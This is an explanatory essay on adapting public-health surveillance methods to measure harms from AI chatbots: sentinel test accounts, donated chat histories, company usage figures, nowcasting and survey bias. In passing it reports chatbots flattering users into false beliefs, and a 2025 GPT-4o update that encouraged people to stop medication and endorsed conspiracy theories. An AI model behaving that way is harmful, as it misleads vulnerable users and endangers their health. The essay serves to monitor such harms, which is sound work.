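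But a change in who sends ratings might explain the increase. If a better model led to fewer complaints about bad code, worrying conversations would make up a larger share of those rated, much as the share of flu-like visits rises when other patients stay away. The ratings themselves would be a bad measure of harm, because users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with disempowerment potential than to the average conversation.

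### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI has published shares of users as well as shares of messages, which brings its figures closer to what the planners want to know. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
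| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These are signs in people's messages, not diagnoses. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. OpenAI also says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. Its guidelines describe unhealthy reliance as attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. But the 0.15% refers only to "potentially heightened levels" of attachment, so some of those users may be perfectly well.

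A weekly figure is also hard to compare with a survey about the past three months. The share over a 13-week quarter would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of attachment every week, and nearly 2% if they were different people each week. The planners' invented rate of 1% lies between the two, so they can't use OpenAI's figure to judge whether 1% is too high. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing a quarterly count of separate accounts.

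OpenAI released these estimates in October 2025 and warned that they might change materially as its definitions and methods improved. It added that later measurements might not be comparable, which would make it hard to follow a trend.

### What company records can and can't replace

The main advantage of company records is their size. If 0.15% of users show a certain sign, the records of a million users would include 1,500 of them, and chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 5%. A survey of 2,000 users would find about three. A company could also update its figures weekly, while a quarterly survey can be months behind.

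The records leave out people who never use AI and people who have quit or moved to another product, and including more users cannot correct this. For example, someone who gives up ChatGPT for a companion app disappears from OpenAI's count and may be worse off than before.

The company can change the result without meaning to. If an update to its classifier (the program that flags conversations) raises the share of attached users it finds from 60% to 80%, the published figure rises by a third even though the users haven't changed. Changes to the chatbot can also affect the figure. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people when a user seems too attached, and some users may respond by keeping their feelings to themselves.

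The planners could ask companies to run the old and new classifiers on the same week's conversations before switching. They could also keep a fixed set of conversations rated by independent clinicians, and have every company's classifier rate the same set each quarter. As a first step, Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave their models so that other companies can apply the same criteria.

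A company also has an interest in what the figures show. When OpenAI announced its estimates, it also reported that an update had cut the rate of undesirable responses in these areas by 65% to 80%, judged by its own guidelines. Outsiders can't check that claim from the announcement, though it may well be accurate. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and that only some companies may choose to report voluntarily. Whether a government can legally require the data depends on who runs the network.

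Even an honest company can overlook a problem in its own records. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and users began to complain online. The new version had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. The company already had the conversations, but it needed the public complaints to notice the problem.

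### Asking people to donate their chats

Researchers can also get records directly from users through *data donation*, in which volunteers download their own records and share them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The volunteers used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, and received $5 for donating them and $2 for a survey.

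The histories covered up to three years, so the researchers could follow the same people over time. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to take the conversation rose from about 11% to almost 50%. But volunteers needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part, which excluded anyone who had tried ChatGPT and soon given up.

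Most people who are eligible to donate their data don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4,600 people answered the screening questions and 2,884 qualified as established weekly users. Of these, 767 (27%) finished the study and donated their ChatGPT histories. Months later, the researchers asked the 767 for their records of paid research work. They received 425 and could use 408.

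The people who sent the second set of records had used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't, which is reassuring. But this comparison leaves out the 2,117 people who qualified and never donated a history, and people with embarrassing conversations have an obvious reason not to donate. Users of companion apps may be somewhat more willing. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), 167 of 303 surveyed users of Replika and Character.AI agreed to donate, although the researchers excluded 37 of them who sent only screenshots.

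At the rates in the ChatGPT study, the planners would have to screen about 12,000 people to get 2,000 histories. If 1% of the donors were dependent, that would be 20 people, of whom perhaps 11 would respond to a second request. Donated data are therefore a poor way to estimate how common dependence is, but they are more useful for finding out what other measurements miss.

For example, researchers can give donors a questionnaire and compare their answers with their chats. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, did this with 766 donors, 195 of whom had at least moderate symptoms of depression. Those 195 had more conversations about mental health (5.7%, compared with 3.1% for the others) and chatted more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m.

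Yet the researchers' best program for identifying these people from their language found only about half of them, and only 34% of the people it flagged had the symptoms, compared with 25% of all donors. Explicit statements about suicide are probably easier to detect than depression. Still, a company would learn much more about how its users are doing by asking some of them.

Donated records can also show how much surveys miss. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues asked a separate group of Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11% said yes. The records of the 408 donors showed that 68% had done so. All the donors used ChatGPT weekly, compared with only 63% of the surveyed workers. Even so, if the donors were typical of weekly users, at least 43% of the surveyed workers should have said yes. An indirect method that hid individual answers raised the figure only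 to 14%, so embarrassment may not be the main reason for the gap. Although most donors had used AI at least once, it had helped with only 1% of their submissions.

Karnam and colleagues point out that people may write differently if they know researchers will read their chats. A donor's first donation avoids this problem because the messages were written before anyone asked for them. But if the same panel donated every quarter, its members would write their later messages knowing that researchers would read them. The planners could instead recruit new donors each quarter and ask for their chats from the past year, which would still show changes over time.

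### Sentinel chickens and test accounts

Public health agencies sometimes use animals as sentinels. The University of Florida guide *Surveillance for Mosquito-Borne Viruses* describes flocks of chickens that officials keep where mosquitoes will bite them. Workers take blood samples every week. A chicken that develops antibodies to a virus must have been exposed to it, and officials can use the bird's location and last negative test to estimate roughly where and when.

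A good sentinel animal has to catch the virus easily, survive, develop antibodies that a laboratory can detect, and not spread the infection. Langevin, Bunning and colleagues tested hens against these criteria in *Experimental infection of chickens as candidate sentinels for West Nile virus* (2001). They infected 21 hens, mostly by mosquito bite. All developed antibodies and none fell ill. The hens had too little virus in their blood to infect many mosquitoes, and only one of 16 passed the virus to a cage mate.

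A test account can do a similar job for AI. The planners would open an account with a known age, language and history, send the same messages every week, and record the answers. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes experiments in which simulated users with various mental health problems talked to chatbots. An automated judge found more concerning behaviour in replies to these users than in replies to a simulated healthy adult making the same kinds of request. Simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally received less concerning replies, except when they sought to depend on the chatbot or planned something risky. A network would therefore need several kinds of account, each making several kinds of request.

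The criteria for sentinel chickens also apply well to test accounts. A test account must be able to encounter the harm, so one that asks only about recipes can't detect bad advice on medication. It must also produce a clear record, and it shouldn't affect other people, for instance by posting false claims or rating answers that a company may use for training.

Test accounts also need replacing, because a chatbot that remembers past conversations may start to treat an old account differently. *Antecedent Avian Immunity Limits Tangential Transmission of West Nile Virus to Humans* describes a similar practice in Californian flocks of 10 hens, where workers replaced birds once five or more had developed antibodies to the virus. Planners could run a few long-lived accounts to study how the chatbot's treatment of them changes, and use new ones to follow the trend.

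Test accounts would be particularly good at detecting the effects of an update. If a test account had been used to send GPT-4o a daily message from a user thinking of stopping their medication, the change in April 2025 might have shown up within a day or two. But one account isn't enough, because companies may give different users different versions, and a company that recognised a test account could treat it specially.

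Testing chickens and testing mosquitoes for the same virus sometimes give different results. *Epidemiologic and environmental characterization of the Re-emergence of St. Louis Encephalitis Virus* reports on 58,648 blood samples taken from chickens in 34 California counties between 2015 and 2020. West Nile antibodies were found in 1,542 birds, and antibodies to the rarer St. Louis encephalitis virus in 26. In several counties and years, chickens had caught the St. Louis virus although no trapped mosquitoes tested positive for it, or mosquitoes tested positive although no chickens did. Officials who relied on only one method would have missed some of the virus's activity.

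Unlike a sentinel chicken, which gets infected, a test account can only record what a chatbot offered. It can't believe a false claim or become dependent.

### Measuring the supply of false claims

To audit chatbots for misinformation, the planners could test the leading chatbots every month on each false claim their panel of doctors had listed. They would count how often a chatbot repeated the claim, corrected it or declined to answer. The results would depend heavily on how the question was worded. "How many days of antibiotics do I need for my flu?" is a harder test than "Do antibiotics cure flu?" because it assumes the claim is true.

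Test accounts that ask only short questions would miss an important part of the problem. Among the conversations in which Sharma and colleagues saw a risk of false belief, the most common cause was flattering agreement with what the user already believed, and outright invention was rare. Most of these conversations also got worse as they went on. Some test accounts should therefore start with a mistaken belief and defend it over dozens of messages.

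The planners would have to weight the results by how many people use each chatbot. If one with 90% of users repeats 5% of the claims, and another with 10% of users repeats half of them, the weighted average is 9.5%, compared with an unweighted average of 27.5%. The weighted figure still doesn't measure the share of all answers that are false, because most people never ask about the claims on the list.

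To compare how false claims spread on social media platforms across Europe, for instance, researchers would need to search for the same topics in every country and give fact-checkers the same rules in every language. They should also sample posts in proportion to views. If 2% of posts are false but each gets ten times as many views as an ordinary post, false posts account for about 17% of views, roughly eight times their share of posts.

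Both methods measure how often chatbots make a claim, but people may ignore a claim they see often, or go on believing one for years after chatbots stop repeating it. Company records occasionally capture belief. In 0.048% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. But most people don't tell a chatbot what they now believe, so the planners would still have to ask their panel.

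## Measuring exposure and correcting for uneven reporting

A count of harm can rise because each use of AI has become more dangerous, because people use AI more, or because they have become readier to report what goes wrong. Roughly:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm reported

Suppose officials in the invented country receive four open reports of psychotic episodes one year and eight the next. The increase could come from twice as many users, twice the risk to each user, or a newspaper story that prompted twice as many families to write in.

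The share of cases reported is usually small because a case can drop out at many steps. Mengesha and colleagues describe six. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and pass the record on. A database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If half of the cases reaching each step passed it, one in 64 would enter the database. If journalists' interest then raised the pass rate at one step from 50% to 75%, the count would grow by half.

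### Personal and ambient exposure

Planners have to decide what counts as exposure before they can separate use from harm. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* borrows a distinction from research on air pollution, where ambient exposure is the pollution in a city's air and personal exposure is the amount one resident breathes in. Personal exposure to AI means choosing to use it, for example by asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure occurs whether or not people choose to use AI. For example, an insurer may use AI to judge the claims of someone who has never opened a chatbot.

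One update to an AI system can change ambient exposure for millions of people in different countries, so this exposure isn't tied to a place as smog is. It also overlaps with personal exposure. For example, people choose to scroll through health posts, but an algorithm determines which posts they see. A survey should therefore measure both kinds of exposure for each person instead of sorting people into two groups.

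To measure personal exposure, the paper recommends recording people's access to AI, the tools they use, how much and for what purpose they use them, and how heavily they rely on them. Reliance can't be the denominator for a rate of dependence, because it is close to the harm being measured. Hours of use have a similar problem. Suppose the share of users who are dependent rises from 1% to 1.5% while average use doubles from two to four hours a week. The rate of dependence per user has risen by half, but the rate per hour of use has fallen by a quarter. Because people who lose control of their use spend more hours on it, dividing by hours would hide some of the harm.

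The planners could use these denominators:

| Harm | Personal exposure | Ambient exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Adults who use a chatbot at least once a week | Probably unimportant |
| Misinformation uptake | Adults who asked a chatbot about their health that month | Adults who heard a chatbot's health advice second-hand; views of health posts made by AI |
| Polarization | Adults who discussed politics with a chatbot | All adults, grouped by how much of the political material they see is made by AI |

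A panel survey can supply the personal denominators, but people misjudge their own digital habits, so planners should check some answers against phone logs. Ambient denominators are much harder to measure, because people often can't tell AI-made text from human writing and so can't reliably report how much they have seen. Dividing by the number of adults is easy but corrects for almost nothing, because that number barely changes from year to year.

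### Press reports and mandatory reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tests how much a press-based count can reveal. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments that couldn't trust their case counts often relied on broad phases, such as acceleration and decline, to decide what to do. The paper proposes six phases for AI harms:

- **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident, which doesn't prove that none took place.
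- **Rare occurrence:** incidents appear now and then, at a low rate for the amount of use.
- **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
- **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate settles at a high level.
- **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
- **Rare and mitigated:** incidents are few and mild because controls work.

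A government might only monitor incidents during the first two phases and send investigators during the next two. The researchers' program assigns a phase by comparing each month's incidents with the long-run average and checking whether they have been rising over three months.

The researchers tried this on self-driving cars because California has mandatory reports to check it against. Companies that test such cars there must report the miles they drive and must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, had 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, drawn from 565 reports, mostly in the press, and had none in 57% of months.

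The two sources barely moved together. The correlation between their monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Shifting the press data by two months to allow for slow reporting raised it only to 0.199, which chance could explain. The phases agreed in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore:

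(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what guessing would achieve.

The test was hard for the press data. In 46 of the 85 months, the database had no incidents and the program assigned the phase "no evidenced occurrence". That phase never applied to the DMV data, so those months could not match. Such small counts are also noisy. If cars averaged 10 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists covered a random 8% of them, the correlation would be only about 0.4. The database also included incidents outside California. Even so, 0.123 is very low, and a sentinel network that relied on press reports would have missed important changes.

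One of these changes came in October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month, and that number fell to almost none. Over the following months, journalists wrote more about the company and incidents in the press database rose slightly, though the rise was small enough to be due to chance.

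The mileage data should have helped to separate danger from use. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the press database's monthly count stayed flat while its rate per million miles drifted down, and the researchers suggest that the incidents came from growing use rather than growing danger. But a downward drift at least that strong would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. Test mileage also didn't grow throughout the period. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) gives a total of 9.1 million miles for the year to November 2023, about 3.3 million more than the year before. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports that the total then fell by half to 4.5 million. Both totals cover only cars on testing permits, so they leave out trips under commercial permits.

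National data show the same thing more convincingly. Mengesha and colleagues used the crash reports that US law requires from operators of self-driving cars. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. The researchers had to extrapolate part of the 2025 mileage.

### What expert reading recovered

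After the California comparison, the researchers examined the press reports without the DMV data. They left out incidents in other states and those involving Teslas, which had human supervision. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents would mostly follow the number of miles driven.

The main turning points were the first recorded incident at Waymo, another robotaxi company, in February 2016; Cruise's first in June 2022; and Cruise's exit from the market after the October 2023 accident. The last two roughly mark the start and end of the riskiest period in the DMV data, but a program that only counted incidents had missed both.

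This is encouraging, but the people who ran the demonstration already knew the industry's history, and no independent panel repeated it. It also recovered changes in how many cars were on the road. The researchers assumed that the cars didn't become more dangerous, so they couldn't have detected an increase in danger. An expert panel for chatbots would need to avoid that assumption, because updates can make a chatbot worse, as one did to GPT-4o in April 2025.

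### Deepfakes and a weak denominator

No agency collects mandatory reports of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. The same researchers used 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a stand-in for exposure, they counted the stars (bookmarks) that users had given eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months, because old software falls out of use. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake", to allow for media attention.

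The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for 43 months, but the raw count didn't surge until 2023. The researchers conclude that deepfakes became a lasting problem before the raw count made this obvious, and that no authority can recall software that anonymous users have already copied.

The rise still appeared after many changes to the method, but GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure. They measure programmers' interest, but not how many deepfakes those programmers make or how many people see them. This matters most for 2025. Of the five periods the researchers compared, February to September 2025 had the most recorded incidents, at 13.2 a month. But stars had grown so much that the adjusted risk was close to average, and the researchers classified the period under their rules as "rare and mitigated". They say they can't tell whether deepfakes had become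 less risky or stars had merely grown faster than incidents.

People want such labels anyway. The AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### Are chatbots handling self-harm better?

Mengesha and colleagues use four simpler classes, which depend only on whether exposure and harm per exposure rise or fall between two periods:

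| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

"Concentrating" means fewer people are exposed but each faces more harm, which calls for targeted protection. If either trend is too uncertain, the researchers leave the question unclassified.

Their main example concerns US users who seek a chatbot's support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a failure if the chatbot encourages the person or doesn't discourage them. The researchers built their estimate in three steps:

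1. They estimated the number of weekly US users of all chatbots from ChatGPT's user totals, the share of its users in the United States, and its share of web traffic. The result rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
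3. They assumed that chatbots failed in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Failing conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share that failed | 60% | 33% | About 45% lower |

The result is classed as "mitigating", even though 1.6 million more conversations failed. A regulator might relax after seeing only the class, or conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous after seeing only the number of failures.

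The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- ChatGPT's rates apply to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers.
- The 0.15%, which OpenAI published in October 2025, held throughout both years.
- Web traffic shows each company's share of users, and the US share of users stayed at 18%.
- Each user who showed these signs had one relevant conversation a week.
- People used ChatGPT's default model, and it failed as often in real conversations as in OpenAI's tests.

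The riskiest assumption is that one company's rates apply to all chatbots, because ChatGPT's share of use fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years. Suppose 40% of the exposed conversations in 2025 were with other chatbots, which still failed 60% of the time. The overall failure rate would be 44%, and the improvement would shrink from 45% to about 27%. If other chatbots had failed less often than ChatGPT in 2024, the improvement could be even smaller or disappear.

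The failure rates are also uncertain. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Results vary by test. The August 2025 model gave acceptable answers to 77% of self-harm conversations in one test, while OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 87% for the same model on a test of suicidal intent and 81% on requests for self-harm instructions.

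The choice of test can change the result considerably. Clinicians who compared models on difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. If the October model failed 8% of the time, GPT-4o would have failed about 17% of the time, not 60%. If we use 17% for the period up to July 2025 and keep the other assumptions, the failure rate would have fallen by only about 15% between the two years, and the number of failing conversations would have risen about two and a half times. Chatbots probably did improve, since all these tests show improvement, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

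Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values within roughly those ranges many times. About 82% of the draws were mitigating and 14% were escalating. They took the difference, about 68%, as the total weight they could classify, divided it between the two classes in proportion to their shares of the draws, and called the rest unclassifiable.

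The 58.6% figure isn't the probability that chatbots became safer. The researchers chose the factors of two and 1.5 by rough judgment. They also drew harm and exposure independently, although they had calculated harm from exposure. If they overestimated the number of users, both harm and exposure would be too high and the failure rate wouldn't change.

### Cases that go unreported

When two sources cover the same harm, their overlap can show how many cases both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose that psychiatrists' monthly cards identify 20 psychotic episodes in a year and open reports identify four, two of which are also on the cards. The cards caught half of the openly reported cases, so they probably caught about half of all cases, which gives a total of 40:

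20 × 4 / 2 = 40

The method assumes that appearing in one source does not make a case more likely to appear in the other. Dramatic cases violate this assumption because both doctors and relatives notice them. If three of the four openly reported cases had also appeared on the cards, the estimate would fall to about 27. With so few cases, one extra match makes a large difference, so the planners should combine several years of data. They would also need enough detail in each report to tell when two reports describe the same patient.

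### Reports that arrive late

Even when people report a harm, they may take months to do so. The self-driving car incidents reached the press database an average of 170 days after they happened. Deepfake incidents since 2021 took an average of 17 days, and half arrived within about a day. Counting cases by the date of the report can make an old case look new, while counting by the date of the harm undercounts recent months because some reports haven't come in yet.

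Nowcasting is the usual way to correct for reporting delays. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) distinguishes it from forecasting because the events have already happened, but analysts don't yet know about all of them. A simple version resembles the chain ladder method, which insurers use to estimate claims that customers haven't filed yet. Analysts use past delays to estimate what share of reports should have arrived by now, then divide each recent count by that share.

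Suppose half of all reports arrive in the month of the harm, another 30% a month later, and the last 20% a month after that. At the end of December, the planners have these figures:

| Month of harm | Reports so far | Share expected by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| November | 48 | 80% | 60 |
| December | 35 | 50% | 70 |

The raw counts suggest that harm has fallen by over 40% since October. After the correction, it seems to have risen by about 17%.

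The correction can also create a false rise. If a lawsuit in the news made people report sooner, so that 70% of December's cases arrived within the month, the true total would be 50 and the estimate of 70 would be 20 too high. The estimate for the most recent month is the least reliable, because each report stands for several that haven't arrived. For this reason, the deepfake researchers limited their correction to five times the reported count and accepted that they might undercount recent incidents.

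Disease surveillance also has reporting delays. Laboratories often report the genetic sequence of a COVID-19 sample weeks after the swab. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a project in which research teams count sequences by swab date. Every week, the teams estimate each variant's share of infections for the past 31 days and predict it for the next 10.

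*Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) found large differences between African countries in how long violent events took to enter a widely used database. If the planners applied one average delay to every source, they would underestimate the recent harm reported by slow ones. They should estimate delays separately for psychiatrists, relatives and journalists, and check them again after any big news story. The quarterly dependence survey doesn't need this correction, because interviewers record answers the same day.

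## Balancing representativeness, timeliness and cost

Correcting for late reports takes only arithmetic, but most other improvements to a network cost money, and some make another part of the network worse. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001), which evaluators still use, defines nine attributes by which CDC judges a surveillance system. The last column of the table applies each attribute to the invented country.

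| Attribute | Meaning | A question for the planners |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | How easy the system is to run | Can a receptionist hand out the questionnaire? |
| Flexibility | How cheaply it adapts to new needs | Can they add a question about a new companion app next quarter? |
| Data quality | How complete and valid the records are | How many people skip the question about cutting back? |
| Acceptability | How willing people and organisations are to take part | Do sites and users agree to join, and do they stay? |
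| Sensitivity | The share of cases it finds, and whether it notices a change | How many dependent users does it miss? |
| Positive predictive value | The share of reported cases that are real | How many people who screen positive are dependent? |
| Representativeness | How well it describes the whole population | Do the people surveyed resemble all weekly users? |
| Timeliness | The speed between steps | How soon after a chatbot update would a new figure arrive? |
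| Stability | Whether it works reliably and is there when needed | Could it survive a budget cut? |

If the planners loosened their definition of a suspected case so that one sign of dependence was enough, they would catch more dependent users but also more people who aren't dependent, so positive predictive value would fall. They could raise it again with more clinical interviews, but these take weeks and some people would refuse them. German and colleagues warn of this chain of effects. They also cite a study in which health officials who contacted doctors themselves found more cases than officials who waited for reports, but didn't find them any sooner.

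The value of fast reporting depends on how quickly a harm develops or spreads. In one US system, officials typically learned of a case of shigellosis, a bowel infection, 11 days after symptoms began, by which time the people the patient infected could have infected others. Dependence on AI probably develops over months, so quarterly figures may be soon enough. A bad chatbot update can reach every user in a day, so detecting its harms in time requires much faster reporting.

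Scoring a system on each attribute can hide its weaknesses, so planners should look at the figures behind the scores. *Evaluation of respiratory pathogens sentinel surveillance system, Jasikan Municipality, Ghana, 2025* (Baffoe, Asumah and colleagues, 2026) used CDC's attributes to assess a hospital that serves as a sentinel site. Its reports arrived on time in 154 of 156 weeks, but 96.4% of the reported cases came from the hospital's own sub-municipality, one of six. The site still scored 2.7 out of 3 for representativeness, partly because it recorded patients of every age and both sexes. It scored 2.6 for stability, although the share of weeks in which staff sent samples to the laboratory fell from 100% in 2022 to 59% in 2024.

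### How closely sentinel data followed COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries tried to count every case (universal surveillance) while their sentinel sites kept running. *A Comparative Analysis of Universal and Sentinel Surveillance Data for Coronavirus Disease* (Redondo-Bravo, Zureick and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods in Argentina, Chile and Mexico. Sentinel sites made up 5.8% of all reporting sites in Argentina, 1.1% in Chile and 7.6% in Mexico. The table gives the correlation between the weekly sentinel and universal figures, where 1 is a perfect match.

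| Measure | Argentina | Chile | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests that were positive | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| All cases | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Outpatient cases | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Hospital cases | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Intensive care admissions | – | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Deaths | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Share of hospital cases in intensive care | – | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Share of hospital cases that died | – | 0.59 | 0.93 |

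Of the 21 correlations, 17 were at least 0.6, which the researchers call strong. The weaker ones mostly came from where each network's coverage was thinnest. Argentina had 57 sentinel clinics but only three sentinel hospitals out of 410, and its sentinel death data tracked national figures poorly and lagged them by about five weeks. Chile's nine sentinel hospitals tracked severe illness well, but its 41 sentinel clinics, out of 4,151, barely tracked outpatient cases, though that comparison covers only five months. For measures with at least a moderate correlation, sentinel data lagged by a week at most.

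This is good evidence that a small network can track a large epidemic, but planners should expect worse results for dependence. The sentinel sites also belonged to the universal system, so both counts included some of the same patients. In Mexico, nearly a quarter of hospitals were sentinel sites, which must have raised the correlations.

COVID-19 also came in steep waves, which are easy to follow, whereas dependence on AI is more likely to grow gradually. Suppose a survey has a typical chance error of 0.5 percentage points. Its results will correlate with the true rate at above 0.99 if that rate varies by about 5 points from one round to the next, but at only about 0.37 if it varies by 0.2 points.

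A sentinel count can correlate highly with the national total and still be far below it. For example, a count that always equals 5% of the total correlates with it perfectly. Sites can also reach capacity. *Utility of sentinel surveillance as an early warning system for emerging pathogens* reports that Puerto Rico's sentinel system never recorded more than 53 COVID-19 cases in a week during the Omicron period, so it couldn't show how large that wave was.

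### Google Flu Trends

Speed was the main advantage of Google Flu Trends, the search-based system that the Texas researchers had treated as one more clinic. Its estimates came out one to two weeks before CDC's ILINet figures, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

Google Flu Trends missed the first US wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, and Google then recalibrated it. In the 2012–13 season, it put the peak three weeks late and at one point estimated more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that CDC reported. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in *Science*, found that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

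The article gives two main explanations. First, Google chose from 50 million search terms those that best matched only 1,152 data points from the CDC, so some were bound to match by chance. For example, searches about high school basketball rise in winter, as flu does, and Google's engineers had to remove them by hand. Second, Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in 2012 that it had begun to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if no more people were ill.

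Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that their bad reputation is probably undeserved, since the best-known criticism followed an unusually bad season. That may be partly right, although a single season doesn't explain two years of high estimates. The fast data had some value when combined with slower data. In the *Science* article's test, the average error was 0.49 percentage points for Google's estimates, 0.31 for a projection from older CDC data, and 0.23 for a model that used both.

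AI companies' usage data could drift in the same way, so planners who use these data will need to check them against a slower, steadier source.

### When 250,000 answers were worse than 1,000

In 2021, researchers could check three US surveys of COVID-19 vaccination against CDC's count of the doses that people had actually received. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared them:

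| Survey | Responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 a round | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its margins of error were wide, and they included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's margins were too narrow to see on a graph, but they were centered on inaccurate estimates.

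Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses and gave tablets to people without internet access. In one round, only 21 respondents came from this offline group, but leaving them out would have raised the vaccination estimate by half a percentage point. The Facebook survey reached only Facebook users. Its operators adjusted the results for age and gender but not for education, so people with no more than a high school education, who were less likely to be vaccinated, made up 21% of the weighted sample but 39% of adults.

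Weighting for education wouldn't have solved the problem by itself. The Census Bureau weighted its survey for education and race, and its estimate was nearly as far off. Small surveys aren't necessarily accurate either. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys the researchers checked also missed the CDC's figure.

Bradley and colleagues explain the errors with a formula:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

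Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answer, and σ is the standard deviation of answers across the population, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it. In a good random sample, ρ is almost zero.

With 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root of the ratio of adults to responses is about 32. If the population is evenly split, a ρ of 0.01 produces an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5, or 16 percentage points. A correlation that small would be hard to notice in most data, but it means that vaccinated people were somewhat more likely to respond. A random sample of about nine people would typically have as large an error as the Facebook survey.

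The survey's operators replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argued that no single number can measure a survey's fitness for every purpose, and that theirs was useful for tracking trends. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) likewise finds such surveys useful for showing relative changes and comparing groups.

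The evidence on this is mixed. The Facebook survey correctly showed vaccination rising, but it exaggerated the rise because its error grew from a few points in January to 17 points in May. Its ranking of the states agreed poorly with the CDC's ranking in March (a rank correlation of 0.31) and fairly well in May (0.78).

### Bias, chance and trends

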